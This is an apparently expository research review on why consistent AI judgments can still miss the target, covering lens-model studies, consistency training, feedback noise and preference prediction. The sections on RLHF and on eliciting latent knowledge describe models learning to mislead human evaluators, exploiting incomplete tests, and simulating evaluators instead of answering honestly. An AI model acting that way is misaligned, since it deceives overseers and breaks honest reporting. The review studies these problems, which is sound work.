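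The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews for not correcting for measurement error, which can bias comparisons between studies. The averages are therefore more useful as a rough guide than as exact values.

### Predictable decisions with the wrong weights

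In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) applied the lens approach to language models making decisions for organisations. In one test, five models classified loan applicants as good or bad risks, using 20 facts about each. The researchers estimated how much weight each model put on each fact and compared these weights with those in a bank's past decisions. A similarity of 1 means the weights are proportional, and 0 means they are unrelated. Predictability in the table runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

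| Model | How predictable its decisions are from the facts | Similarity to the bank's weights | Agreement with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.944 | −0.246 | 44.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.939 | −0.043 | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.930 | −0.033 | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.930 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.907 | 0.057 | 53.5% |

Every model followed a highly regular rule but agreed with the bank about as often as a coin flip would. The bank's own decisions were much less predictable (0.776). Disagreeing with the bank isn't always a fault, since the bank gave weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers in its past decisions. But the regularity of the models' decisions was not evidence of whether they were using the bank's rule.

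In the other test, ten models decided whether a court had found a violation of the right to a fair trial in 1,000 past cases. The similarity between each model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.211 to 0.844 and correlated strongly with accuracy (0.85). Similarity of weights is close to G but not identical, because different weights can lead to the same decisions when cues overlap, as they often do.

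Three models that started with lower similarity improved significantly when told the court's weights. Telling the models the bank's weights helped much less, and agreement with the bank stayed near chance. Similar information helps people too. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved more when they learned how the cues relate to the criterion, but found no evidence that seeing the correct answer after each judgment helped.

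### A task with known reference points

A model's choices can depend on the wrong features of a question. Huynh (2026) measured this in *Consistency Without Alignment* with a task adapted from the board game *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong*. A model sees two lists of ten objects and is told which object from each list belongs to a secret pair. It must then send just one of six size descriptions to help someone who sees only the lists pick out that pair from the 100 possible ones.

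If the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" describes them best. But 468 of the 1,118 objects in the task's vocabulary are about that size. "About the size of a chicken egg" is a slightly worse description, but it fits only 231 objects, so it may narrow the search more.

The fit f(o, h) of description o to pair h can be calculated exactly. An object gets 1 if its size is within the description's range and exp(−distance/width) if it is outside, where width is the width of the range. The pair gets the lower of its two objects' values. If all pairs are equally likely at first, the listener's probability for the secret pair h* after receiving o is

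P(h* | o) = f(o, h*) / Σ f(o, h)

where the sum runs over all 100 pairs. In the grapefruit example, the football description has a fit of 1.00 and the egg description 0.58, but the egg description gives the secret pair a higher probability.

Of the three reference choosers, the best-fit chooser picks the best-fitting description, the Bayesian chooser picks the description that makes P(h* | o) highest, and the random chooser picks at random. Huynh rescaled the probabilities so that the least helpful option on each menu scores 0 and the most helpful scores 1. On 125 items where the best-fit and Bayesian choices differ, the random chooser averages 0.459, the best-fit chooser 0.691 and the Bayesian chooser 1.

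Each model saw every item twice, with the options in different orders. The raw match rate would be misleading, because a model that picks one option 93% of the time matches itself on about 87% of items without using the objects. Huynh therefore subtracted the agreement expected from each model's general preference for certain options. A positive remainder means the choice depends on the item.

The experiment included seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Huynh used three rules to calculate each model's choices from the probabilities it gave to the options. The main rule takes an option's log-probability and subtracts the log-probability it gets when the objects are missing from the prompt. The other two use the option's total log-probability or its average per token (a word or piece of a word). The table gives the score for four of the models, with item dependence in brackets.

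| Model | Main rule | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 (0.260) | 0.654 (0.143) | 0.655 (0.221) |
| Qwen3-8B before instruction training | 0.503 (0.154) | 0.481 (0.216) | 0.493 (0.182) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.472 (0.146) | 0.598 (0.048) | 0.601 (0.069) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.498 (0.048) | 0.555 (0.130) | 0.543 (0.109) |

Choices depended on the item in all 21 combinations of model and rule. But in eight, the score was statistically indistinguishable from random choice, and in five, the chosen descriptions fit the pair worse than random ones. No combination reached the best-fit chooser's score. Huynh could not identify which feature of the items the models responded to, but ruled out the position of the options and a general preference for certain options.

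The results depend heavily on the scoring rule. OLMo-2-7B looks random under the main rule but clearly better than random under the other two, where its choices depend less on the item. Across all 21 combinations of model and rule, the correlation between item dependence and distance from random was only 0.30. Calculated separately for each rule from Huynh's published figures, it is 0.65 for the main rule, 0.46 for the average and −0.26 for the total. With seven models per rule, these correlations are imprecise, so the experiment doesn't settle how closely the two measures are related. The cases where choices clearly depend on the item but scores are near random are stronger evidence, especially Qwen3-8B before instruction training, which shows this pattern under every rule.

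The results have other limits. With 125 items, a score indistinguishable from random could still be somewhat better than random. The models' choices did not reliably depend on the item in any of the three other kinds of description Huynh tried. People have not yet done the task, and the Bayesian chooser assumes a listener who doesn't think about the sender's strategy.

### Training for consistency

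If consistency came from learning the right rule, we might expect training for consistency to teach that rule. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Language models often change a correct answer to match a wrong hint. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. The researchers compared four methods on two small models, using multiple-choice questions. The methods match the model's output text, its internal activity, its attention to parts of the question, or how often it gives the suggested answer.

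All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less. But on questions the models got wrong without help, the methods reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The difference between the two drops ranged from −0.02 to 0.07 across the four methods. The models had originally followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions.

If a task rewards a model for giving the same answer with and without a hint, the model can score perfectly by ignoring every hint. One method used the model's own unaided answer as the training target even when the hint was correct. For Gemma-2-2B, that answer contradicted the correct hint in 144 of 239 cases.

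Whether this training helps depends on how often the hints are right. Suppose a model answers a share k of questions correctly without hints, hints are right with probability q whatever the question, and training cuts the influence of right and wrong hints alike by d. Accuracy rises by d·k(1−q), from questions where a wrong hint would have misled the model, and falls by d·(1−k)q, from questions where a right hint would have corrected it. The net change is d(k−q). If the model is right 60% of the time without hints, ignoring a source that is right 20% of the time improves its accuracy, but ignoring an expert who is right 90% of the time reduces it.

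The invariance was also narrow. The training hints always came before the question, and most of the benefit disappeared when hints came after the answer options. For one method on Llama-3.1-8B, training removed 82% of wrong-hint following when the hint came before the options but 17% when it came after them, even for hints that were about equally persuasive before training. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the correct answers to choose the training targets, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They do not claim that selective training is impossible, and they cite other work that rewards correct answers under both correct and wrong hints and keeps correct hints useful.

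### Noise or several stable orderings

Inconsistent choices don't always come from random error. A chooser might switch between several rules, each of them perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge ranks explanations A, B and C by clarity a third of the time, by brevity a third, and by its examples a third:

| Standard | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Clarity | A, B, C |
| Brevity | B, C, A |
| Examples | C, A, B |

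A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Each ranking is transitive, but the overall choices form a cycle, which more repetitions would confirm.

If a model's choices come from a single noisy ranking, in which every option has a fixed value and each comparison adds independent noise of the same kind to both options, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for violations of this condition in seven open models. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 city populations and 50 radioactive half-lives. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for a single noisy ranking to explain, including when the researchers kept the wording and order of the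 options fixed.

They then fitted a model that first picks one of several rankings, with probability π_k, and then chooses between items i and j using that ranking's values θ. Within ranking k, the probability of choosing i is

α_k/2 + (1−α_k) · 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))

where α_k is the share of purely random choices. When the researchers hid all the comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest, this mixture usually did as well as or better than a single ranking. It helped most with the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

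A stable ranking can still be wrong. Denver is 19th among US cities by population, but the ranking that accounted for most of DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices put it 41st, and another that accounted for 29% put it third. For half-lives, three models' choices fit a single ranking almost perfectly. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge may settle on one uninformative ranking, while models with partial knowledge switch between several. If so, a model that chooses consistently could know less than one that switches.

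The data rule out a single ranking with independent noise, but the evidence for separate rankings is still indirect. Errors correlated between comparisons could produce similar patterns, some of the fits did not converge well, and nobody has linked the rankings to anything inside the models.

### Inconsistency in the person giving feedback

Feedback has its own consistency, which limits how well anyone can predict it. Suppose a person compares each pair of explanations twice, without remembering the earlier choice, and chooses the same one on a share A of pairs. If the person picks their usual favorite in a pair with probability m, the best possible prediction of their next choice is right with probability m, and two choices agree with probability m² + (1−m)². Over many pairs, the best possible accuracy must therefore lie between

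A and (1 + √(2A−1))/2

If a person agrees with themselves 82% of the time, the limit on how often a model can match their choices is between 82% and 90%. It is 82% if the person is certain about some pairs and has no preference on the others, and 90% if they are equally reliable on all pairs. For a person who agrees with themselves 70% of the time, the limit is between 70% and 82%, so a model that matches 80% of their choices may already have learned almost everything there is to learn about their preferences.

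This limit applies to predicting single choices. With enough feedback, a model can average out the person's random errors and learn their stable preferences more accurately than any single choice shows them, but it will also learn the mistakes they make consistently.

An organisation's past decisions set a similar limit on accuracy. A regression on the bank's decisions matched them only 71.5% of the time. Weller and Barkett treat this as a ceiling for a model that uses the bank's weights, but some of the mismatches may occur because the regression lacks relevant information, or because the bank followed rules that a weighted sum can't express. Only repeated decisions on the same case could show how many of the mismatches are due to the bank's inconsistency.

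People who give feedback may also not share a single rule for the model to learn. Chawla and colleagues found three rankings in human answers to the moral dilemmas. One mostly protected children and pregnant women (59% of choices), another favoured people of high status (26%), and a third accounted for the other 15%. A model trained on the combined answers could predict the majority's choices well but a particular person's badly.

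### What consistency can detect

Low consistency shows that a judge's accuracy is limited, even when the correct answers are unknown. If a judge's scores have a test–retest correlation of ρ, and the random part of the scores is independent of everything else, their correlation with any criterion can't exceed √ρ. For a judge with ρ = 0.5, that limit is 0.71, so developers can reject it before paying for human labels.

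This is why *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks that a judge's ratings stay stable across prompts, with a reliability above 0.7, before comparing the judge with people. Without this check, random error could look like a real difference in taste. Norman and colleagues also recommend testing repeatability with at least three runs, but they advise developers to measure position bias before trusting a judge that scores above 0.95.

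Consistency checks can also reveal a flawed test. When Huynh had the models answer with the letter labelling an option, their choices no longer depended on the objects, and in 11 of 32 test conditions the model gave the same letter every time. The test was measuring a preference for certain letters. A developer who looked only at the average score could easily have concluded that the models didn't understand the task.

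Random inconsistency is often easy to fix, too. If the less consistent judge in the lens example scores each explanation five times and its errors are independent, averaging the scores raises its achievement from 0.46 to 0.65. The same averaging raises the achievement of the consistent judge with the wrong weights only from 0.15 to 0.16.

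## Does it help if the target can be observed directly?

Developers often measure consistency because they can't get correct answers. Sometimes they can, as when a program times a kernel or a person says which of two photographs they prefer. Such targets aren't necessarily easier to learn, because the model still has to infer some targets that the scorer can observe directly. In other cases, the model can read a target that the scorer can't observe.

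| | The model can read the target from the item | The model has to infer the target |
|---|---|---|
| **The scorer sees the target** | Is this sum correct? The scorer has the answer key, and the model can do the addition. | How often will other papers cite this one? The scorer looks up the count years later, but the model has only the paper. |
| **The scorer has to infer the target** | Does this long story support this answer? The scorer has three minutes to skim it, but the model has the whole text. | Will readers understand this explanation? Both have only the text. |

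The right cell depends on how developers define the target. They can find out which of two research proposals a particular scientist prefers by asking her, but they can't observe which one would lead to better research until someone has done the work.

### Feedback on appearances

A scorer who can't see the target has to judge answers by how they look. Two answers that look equally good get the same score even if one is wrong, so correcting an answer raises its score only if the correction also makes it look better.

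Suppose a model's answers are correct with probability c, and a reviewer approves a share h of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

approval = c·h + (1 − c)·f

A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If it is right c = 50% of the time, and the reviewer approves h = 80% of its right answers and f = 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. Raising c by ten points brings approval to 64%, while raising f by ten points brings it to 65%, because approval rises by h − f per unit of c and by 1 − c per unit of f. The advantage of persuasion is greater on harder tasks, where 1 − c is larger, and with weaker reviewers, for whom h − f is smaller. If the reviewer sees the target, h is 1 and f is 0, so approval equals c and persuasion doesn't raise it.

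Random mistakes do less harm. A reviewer who sometimes clicks the wrong button has an f above zero, but nothing in the answer can change f. The model can exploit the reviewer's errors only if features of the answer, such as confident wording or invented quotations, make the reviewer more likely to approve it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model on people's judgments and then training a language model to score well with it. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to decide whether it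 was correct. The evaluators had the passage and the students could run the program, so it was mostly the time limit that kept them from observing the target directly.

For the programs, the training reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, 0.59 with this reward, and only 0.49 with actual correctness.

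| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness did not change, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but had fewer of the errors people usually check for.

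These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the version on the ICLR Blogposts site, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The formula above implies the same incentive, but we don't yet know how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect on people. The programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues, in which a model learned to exploit incomplete tests, is better evidence that models exploit what a scorer can't see, though the scorer was a program rather than a person.

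### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may contain information that its scorer can't check. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report that information, even about facts hidden from the people asking. Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem in 2021 and distinguished two kinds of reporter. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents as true, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Both give the same answer on questions that people judge correctly.

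Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a mathematical problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, including the model's answer and its reward. Let Y be the truth, E the evaluator's best guess, and x everything the model observes. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches E and 0 otherwise. Two policies matter:

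honest answer = the value y with the highest P(Y = y | x)

simulated evaluation = the value y with the highest P(E = y | x)

The first theorem covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that these two formulas sometimes give different answers. Any model that earns the highest possible expected reward must then simulate the evaluator. Suppose a model is certain that a program contains a subtle flaw of a kind that reviewers overlook 80% of the time. Calling the program correct earns 0.8 on average, and calling it faulty earns 0.2. If reviewers overlooked such flaws only 30% of the time, calling it faulty would earn 0.7, and honesty would be the better policy. On yes-or-no questions, the evaluator's mistakes therefore reward dishonesty only where the model can tell that the evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right.

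The second theorem, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other cases. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then both earn full reward in training. If the training method selects models only by their reward, it may produce either one. Suppose engineers label a set of programs perfectly, and the model later has to judge programs with flaws too subtle for the engineers to detect. The labels don't determine whether the model should predict the truth or the engineers' verdict.

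This is the earlier problem of two rules that agree on every scored case. The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. A method that produced honest models 99% of the time would be consistent with the theorem, so "impossibility" in the title means only that training can't guarantee an honest model.

The theorems also make the simplifying assumptions that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question asks for the value of one of them, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. The first theorem also assumes that an answer affects the world only through the reward, which would exclude a model whose advice people act on. Friedl and colleagues note that if the model and the developers didn't share a description of the world, it could be hard even to define an honest answer, since a question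 might refer to something that has no counterpart in the model's description.

### Which assumption an escape has to drop

If an evaluator fails on some new cases, a training method can guarantee honesty only if it selects the honest model over others that score equally well. Developers could base that selection on evidence about the model's internal workings, or rely on a tendency of the learning process to produce honest answers. Real training is more likely to produce some solutions than others, so it is a strong assumption that it has no bias among equally scoring models, but nobody has shown that this bias reliably favours honesty.

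Developers could also drop the assumption that the evaluator eventually makes mistakes. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Better tools can likewise make latent facts observable to evaluators, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a description of the evaluator to each training prompt and, after training, describing a better evaluator than any the model has encountered. This relies on how models generalise. A model that simulates evaluators would then do no harm, provided it can work out what the better one would reward.

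In their test, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter model says whether the answer is correct. If the user is wrong, the model receives a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s is a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represents how easily flattery sways the evaluator. The prompt includes a label that states this number as a percentage. With a label of 0%, which never appeared in training, the model averaged 73.8% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without labels. The standard deviation between runs was 19.3 points, because the model learned to follow the label in six of the nine runs but continued to agree with users too often in the other three.

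This experiment was an easier test of labels than questions that people can't check would be. If s is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so training without labels doesn't favor honesty. With labels, the model can learn that correcting the answer earns more whenever s is below 1, which is half of the training cases. It then only has to extend that pattern down to 0%. The scorer also knew every sum, and the researchers added the false rewards on purpose, so the experiment varies how suggestible the evaluator is but not what the evaluator can see.

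### What a model can read from the item

Whether the model can read the target from an item depends partly on whether someone can state what to look for. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides people's shared preferences into three parts. A program can check the verifiable part, such as whether a code change breaks a test that used to pass. The articulable part, such as whether the message with the code explains what changed and why, requires judgment, but people can describe it. The tacit part is what people agree on but struggle to describe, and it may explain why some preferences can be predicted from examples but not from any stated criteria.

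The researchers collected 2.8 million texts and about 317 million real judgments of them, including votes on stories, decisions to accept papers, and literary prizes. They built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields from this data and compared three predictors on each task. The first used only the results of programs. The second also used a language model's ratings on written criteria. The third was a language model trained on the texts themselves, along with those results and ratings. All three learned from past judgments and were tested on texts whose prompts or questions had not appeared in training.

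They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a preferred text higher than one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For votes on short stories on Reddit, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the second predictor's AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that unlimited further searching would raise it only to 0.668. The third predictor reached 0.79. The criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.79 − 0.5), or 57%, of what the model could predict from the text.

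Some of the third predictor's lead came from cues unrelated to a story's quality. When the researchers controlled for 70 such cues, its AUC fell by 0.05, about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Its lead shrank but remained, and the researchers estimate that stated criteria miss 34–43% of the predictable preference in this task. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% overall, although individual tasks varied.

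The gaps affect which text a predictor chooses. When the second and third predictors picked different papers as the most cited in a group, the third was right 4.4 times as often as the second. When they disagreed about which answer to a mathematics question had been accepted, the third was right 1.4 times as often. A developer who replaces examples with a written rubric can therefore lose much more accuracy in some tasks than in others.

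A property that can be checked exactly may still not be the target. In mathematics, the target was which answer the person asking would accept. Programs that checked the correctness of formulas and proofs predicted this with an AUC of at most 0.55, while written criteria reached 0.65–0.66. The programs may have checked informal proofs badly, but people also accept answers because they are clear or short, which correctness checks don't measure.

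Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations for the gaps, including badly written criteria, weak judge models, and texts the model might have seen before, and none fully explained them. They don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, and cues they failed to find could still account for part of the gaps. The gap tended to be larger in tasks where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This fits the idea that communities develop standards nobody writes down, but tasks with many voters also differ in other ways.

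### Predicting researchers' preferences

Anthropic tested whether models can predict a judgment that is hard even for experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals in AI safety and asked ten researchers in the field to rate them. The researchers rated proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

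Other researchers' ratings implied the same preference in 77% of pairs. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, predicted it in 60%, and the worst model did so in about 41%. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or 5.2 points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other models as within two standard deviations of chance.

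Even Fable 5's result needs caution because it is the highest of 19 scores. If 19 models guessed independently, the expected best score would be 50 + 1.84 × 5.2, or about 60%. This selection effect is smaller for real models because they share biases and face the same pairs. But each proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, which makes every score less certain. Fable 5's accuracy also rose with reasoning effort, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. This is better evidence that it has some ability, but both comparisons use the same small benchmark.

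Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

Examples of earlier preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a researcher liked, then looked for those techniques. This rule can fit the examples well but still fail on a proposal that uses a favourite technique badly.

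The researchers' disagreements show that a proposal's text leaves out much of the target. Misreading accounted for 17% of disagreements, and discussion can correct that. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on what makes research valuable. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, so the expert figure of 77% applies only to unusually clear pairs. That figure also measures agreement with a colleague, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced better research.

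### Predicting one person's taste

Models did much better in a study of photographs. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi asked 30 people in their twenties to rate 300 photographs each from 1 to 5, in steps of 0.5. A language model interviewed each person about their taste. After reading the interview, a language model described aspects of the pictures such as story or mood. The system combined these descriptions with an image-recognition network tuned to that person's ratings. The researchers tested it on 45 photographs that it had not used to learn the person's taste.

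The system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, about one step on the scale. Other participants studied the person's other 255 ratings and a summary of the interview, but predicted the same ratings less accurately than every automated method. The system's error was also smaller than the average difference between the person's original ratings and the ratings they gave the same photographs more than two weeks later.

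Most of this success came from the image network, which had an error of 0.561 on its own and was already more accurate than the person's second ratings. Adding the descriptions and the interview improved accuracy by only 2.3%. The improvement was larger for the 59 photographs that people had given the top score, where the error fell by 21% on average. The network also had an advantage over the human predictors because it had learned from many other people's ratings of photographs in the same collection before it saw this person's.

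A system can predict someone's first rating more accurately than their second rating does without knowing their taste better than they do. Suppose each rating equals a stable preference plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same size. The difference between the two ratings then contains noise from both, but a perfect prediction of the stable preference misses the first rating only by the noise in that rating. Its average error would be 1/√2, or about 71%, of the average gap between the two ratings, so a system can be well short of perfect and still beat the second rating.

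Abe and colleagues also conclude that the human predictors were biased towards their own taste. They correlated each predictor's error (prediction minus true rating) with the difference in taste (predictor's own rating minus true rating) and found positive correlations in almost all cases. But both quantities subtract the same true rating, which tends to produce a positive correlation by itself. A predictor who guessed 3 for every photograph would usually show a positive correlation too, so this calculation can't distinguish a bias towards one's own taste from poor prediction.

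A photograph doesn't show a person's taste, so the photograph system had to infer its target, as the models in TASTE did. In both studies, the raters could report their own preferences. But the photograph system had 255 ratings from the person whose taste it was predicting, and the new photographs came from the same collection. The models in TASTE had to compare technical arguments with few or no examples from the researcher whose preferences they were predicting. The studies also measured success differently, so they don't show that photographs are easier because taste is more observable in them.

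### What remains when the target is visible

If the scorer can observe the target directly in every case, its errors about the target are no longer a source of failure. The model can't earn reward by persuading the scorer, and it has no scoring mistakes to imitate. But pursuing a different goal may still earn full reward on every training case, and observing those same cases more clearly can't rule out that goal. Gallego's software measured kernel speed directly, and some kernels still failed on configurations the loop had never timed.

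Exact scoring doesn't remove selection effects either. In the earlier example of choosing among 100 prompts, the scorer had every correct answer, yet luck with the questions still inflated the winner's score. If the scorer had mis-scored a random 10% of answers, the standard error would have risen only from 6.9 to 7.0 points, but the real differences between prompts would have appeared a fifth smaller.

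Models can also learn proxy cues when people report the target perfectly. Votes on stories record exactly how people voted, but the model that Spangher and colleagues trained on them still learned cues unrelated to quality. In TASTE, the question behind a proposal was relevant but misled the models.

None of these experiments varies observability alone. Harris and colleagues changed both the rewards and the labels. In their medical and scientific tests, Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weaker judge with a stronger one that saw the same answers. Spangher and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed what the predictor received, but the predictor that read the full text also had far more information to learn from. The closest comparison for scorers comes from the disputed experiments by Wen and colleagues. One of their reward models imitated people who had judged answers without a time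 limit, and the other imitated ordinary chatbot users. Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with both, but the two groups had also judged different material.

A cleaner experiment would show the same answers to two groups of similar scorers and give only one group a way to check them. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each group's feedback, then test both copies on new cases with known answers. To test whether the evidence also helps the model, they could give it to half the copies at test time while keeping the cases and the amount of feedback constant.

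## Is the criterion missing from the model, or present and unused?

A wrong prediction on an unseen item doesn't show which step failed. Suppose a developer shows a model many pairs of explanations, tells it which text in each pair readers understood better, and then asks about a new pair. The model picks a long, padded text over a short, clear one. Perhaps the longer text was better in every pair it saw, so it had no evidence against judging by length. Perhaps it had the evidence but didn't infer that understanding was the criterion. It might represent internally which text is clearer but not use that information in its answer. Or it might take clarity into account but give more weight to a prior, a tendency it had before it saw the examples.

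One test that helps tell these failures apart uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text).

| Failure | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never got the evidence | Ask for its rule, and check which other rules fit the cases it saw | Several rules fit | Collect cases on which those rules disagree |
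| The model did not infer the criterion | Ask for its rule, then supply the correct one | Only one rule fits, the model states another, and its predictions improve with the right one | Supply the rule, or train the model to infer it |
| The model represents the criterion but does not use it | Probe the activations, then alter them | The probe is right where the answer is wrong, and altering what the probe reads doesn't change the answer | Train the step from representation to answer, or restate the information in the prompt |
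| A prior overrides the criterion | Supply the rule, then change the cue while holding the criterion fixed | The model applies the rule to neutral cases, but changing the cue changes its answer | Choose a model whose prior fits the rule, or train on cue-conflict items |

Supplying the rule does not fully settle whether the model lacked it. If predictions improve, the model can apply the rule, but it may already have represented the same information without using it. A model can also have several failures at once, so fixing one may have little effect until the developer fixes another.

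### Gathering evidence and using it

An agent that chooses its own actions partly determines what evidence it sees. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses seven purpose-built text games to separate a failure to gather evidence from a failure to use it. An agent plays ten rounds of a game, and the rounds share a hidden regularity that the researchers know.

In one game, the agent has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. In one version, the target is always 592, 781 or 926. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. An agent that knows the three numbers needs at most two, because if it guesses 781 first and is wrong, the feedback shows which of the other two is right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still started the ninth round by halving the range, although the first eight had used only these three numbers.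 Nobody had told it that the rounds were related.

In another run, Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the pattern but didn't use it. The range was 365 to 10,365, and the targets always fell between 1,400 and 2,400. Before the last round, the model noted that the earlier targets ran from 1,461 to 2,278, then guessed 5,365, the midpoint of the full range. This made only a modest difference, since halving the full range takes up to 14 guesses and halving the targets' actual range takes up to 10. But more evidence would not have helped, because the model had already described the pattern.

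To measure the two abilities separately, Mittal and colleagues had one agent play the first K rounds, then gave its full history to a second agent, which played the rest. Changing only the first agent shows how useful its evidence is, while changing only the second shows how well it uses the evidence it inherits. They compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained on single rounds and the other trained on whole sequences to maximize total reward. The table shows the sequence-trained version's advantage in each role in the number game. Each range covers the results with either version in the other role.

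| Rounds before the handover | Gain from gathering better evidence | Gain from using evidence better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7–4.4% | 25.3–30.1% |
| 4 | 2.5–14.2% | 16.4–29.5% |
| 6 | 2.9–16.9% | 13.0–28.5% |
| 8 | 11.6–17.4% | 16.3–22.7% |

The second agent could also earn more by playing each round better, without using the history. This probably isn't the main reason, because the published averages imply that both versions earned about the same in the first round (0.36 and 0.35), when there was no history to use. In other games, the relative size of the two gains varied, so a developer can't assume that using evidence is always the weaker ability.

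### Asking for the rule and supplying it

A developer who supplies all the evidence can rule out the first failure by checking that only one rule fits the evidence. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, did this with 48 artificial rules. Each item had seven or eight attributes, rated low, medium or high, and each rule used at most four of them. A rule might require attribute 1 to be medium or high and attribute 5 to be low or medium. Other rules required any one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them. The researchers compared every possible rule with the examples and found that only one fitted in 47 of the 48 cases with 100 examples, and in all 48 with 200.

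They then tested, in three ways, four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The ranges cover all four models and all three kinds of rule, and guessing would give 50%.

| How the prediction was made | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|
| The model predicted directly from the examples | 67–83% |
| The model stated a rule, and the prediction followed that rule | 50–63% |
| The model applied the correct rule, supplied by the researchers | 64–100% |

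The models had enough evidence and could usually apply a rule they were given, so the weak step was working out a rule from the examples and stating it. They listed far too many attributes as relevant, 6.6 to 7.5 on average, which is nearly all of them, and they never named exactly the right set.

The stated rule is still a poor guide to what a model has learned. On a shared set of questions, a model's stated rule gave the wrong answer to 32–39% of the questions that the model had answered correctly without stating a rule. A model may predict by comparing a new item with similar examples and never form a rule, so a wrong stated rule doesn't mean that the model learned nothing.

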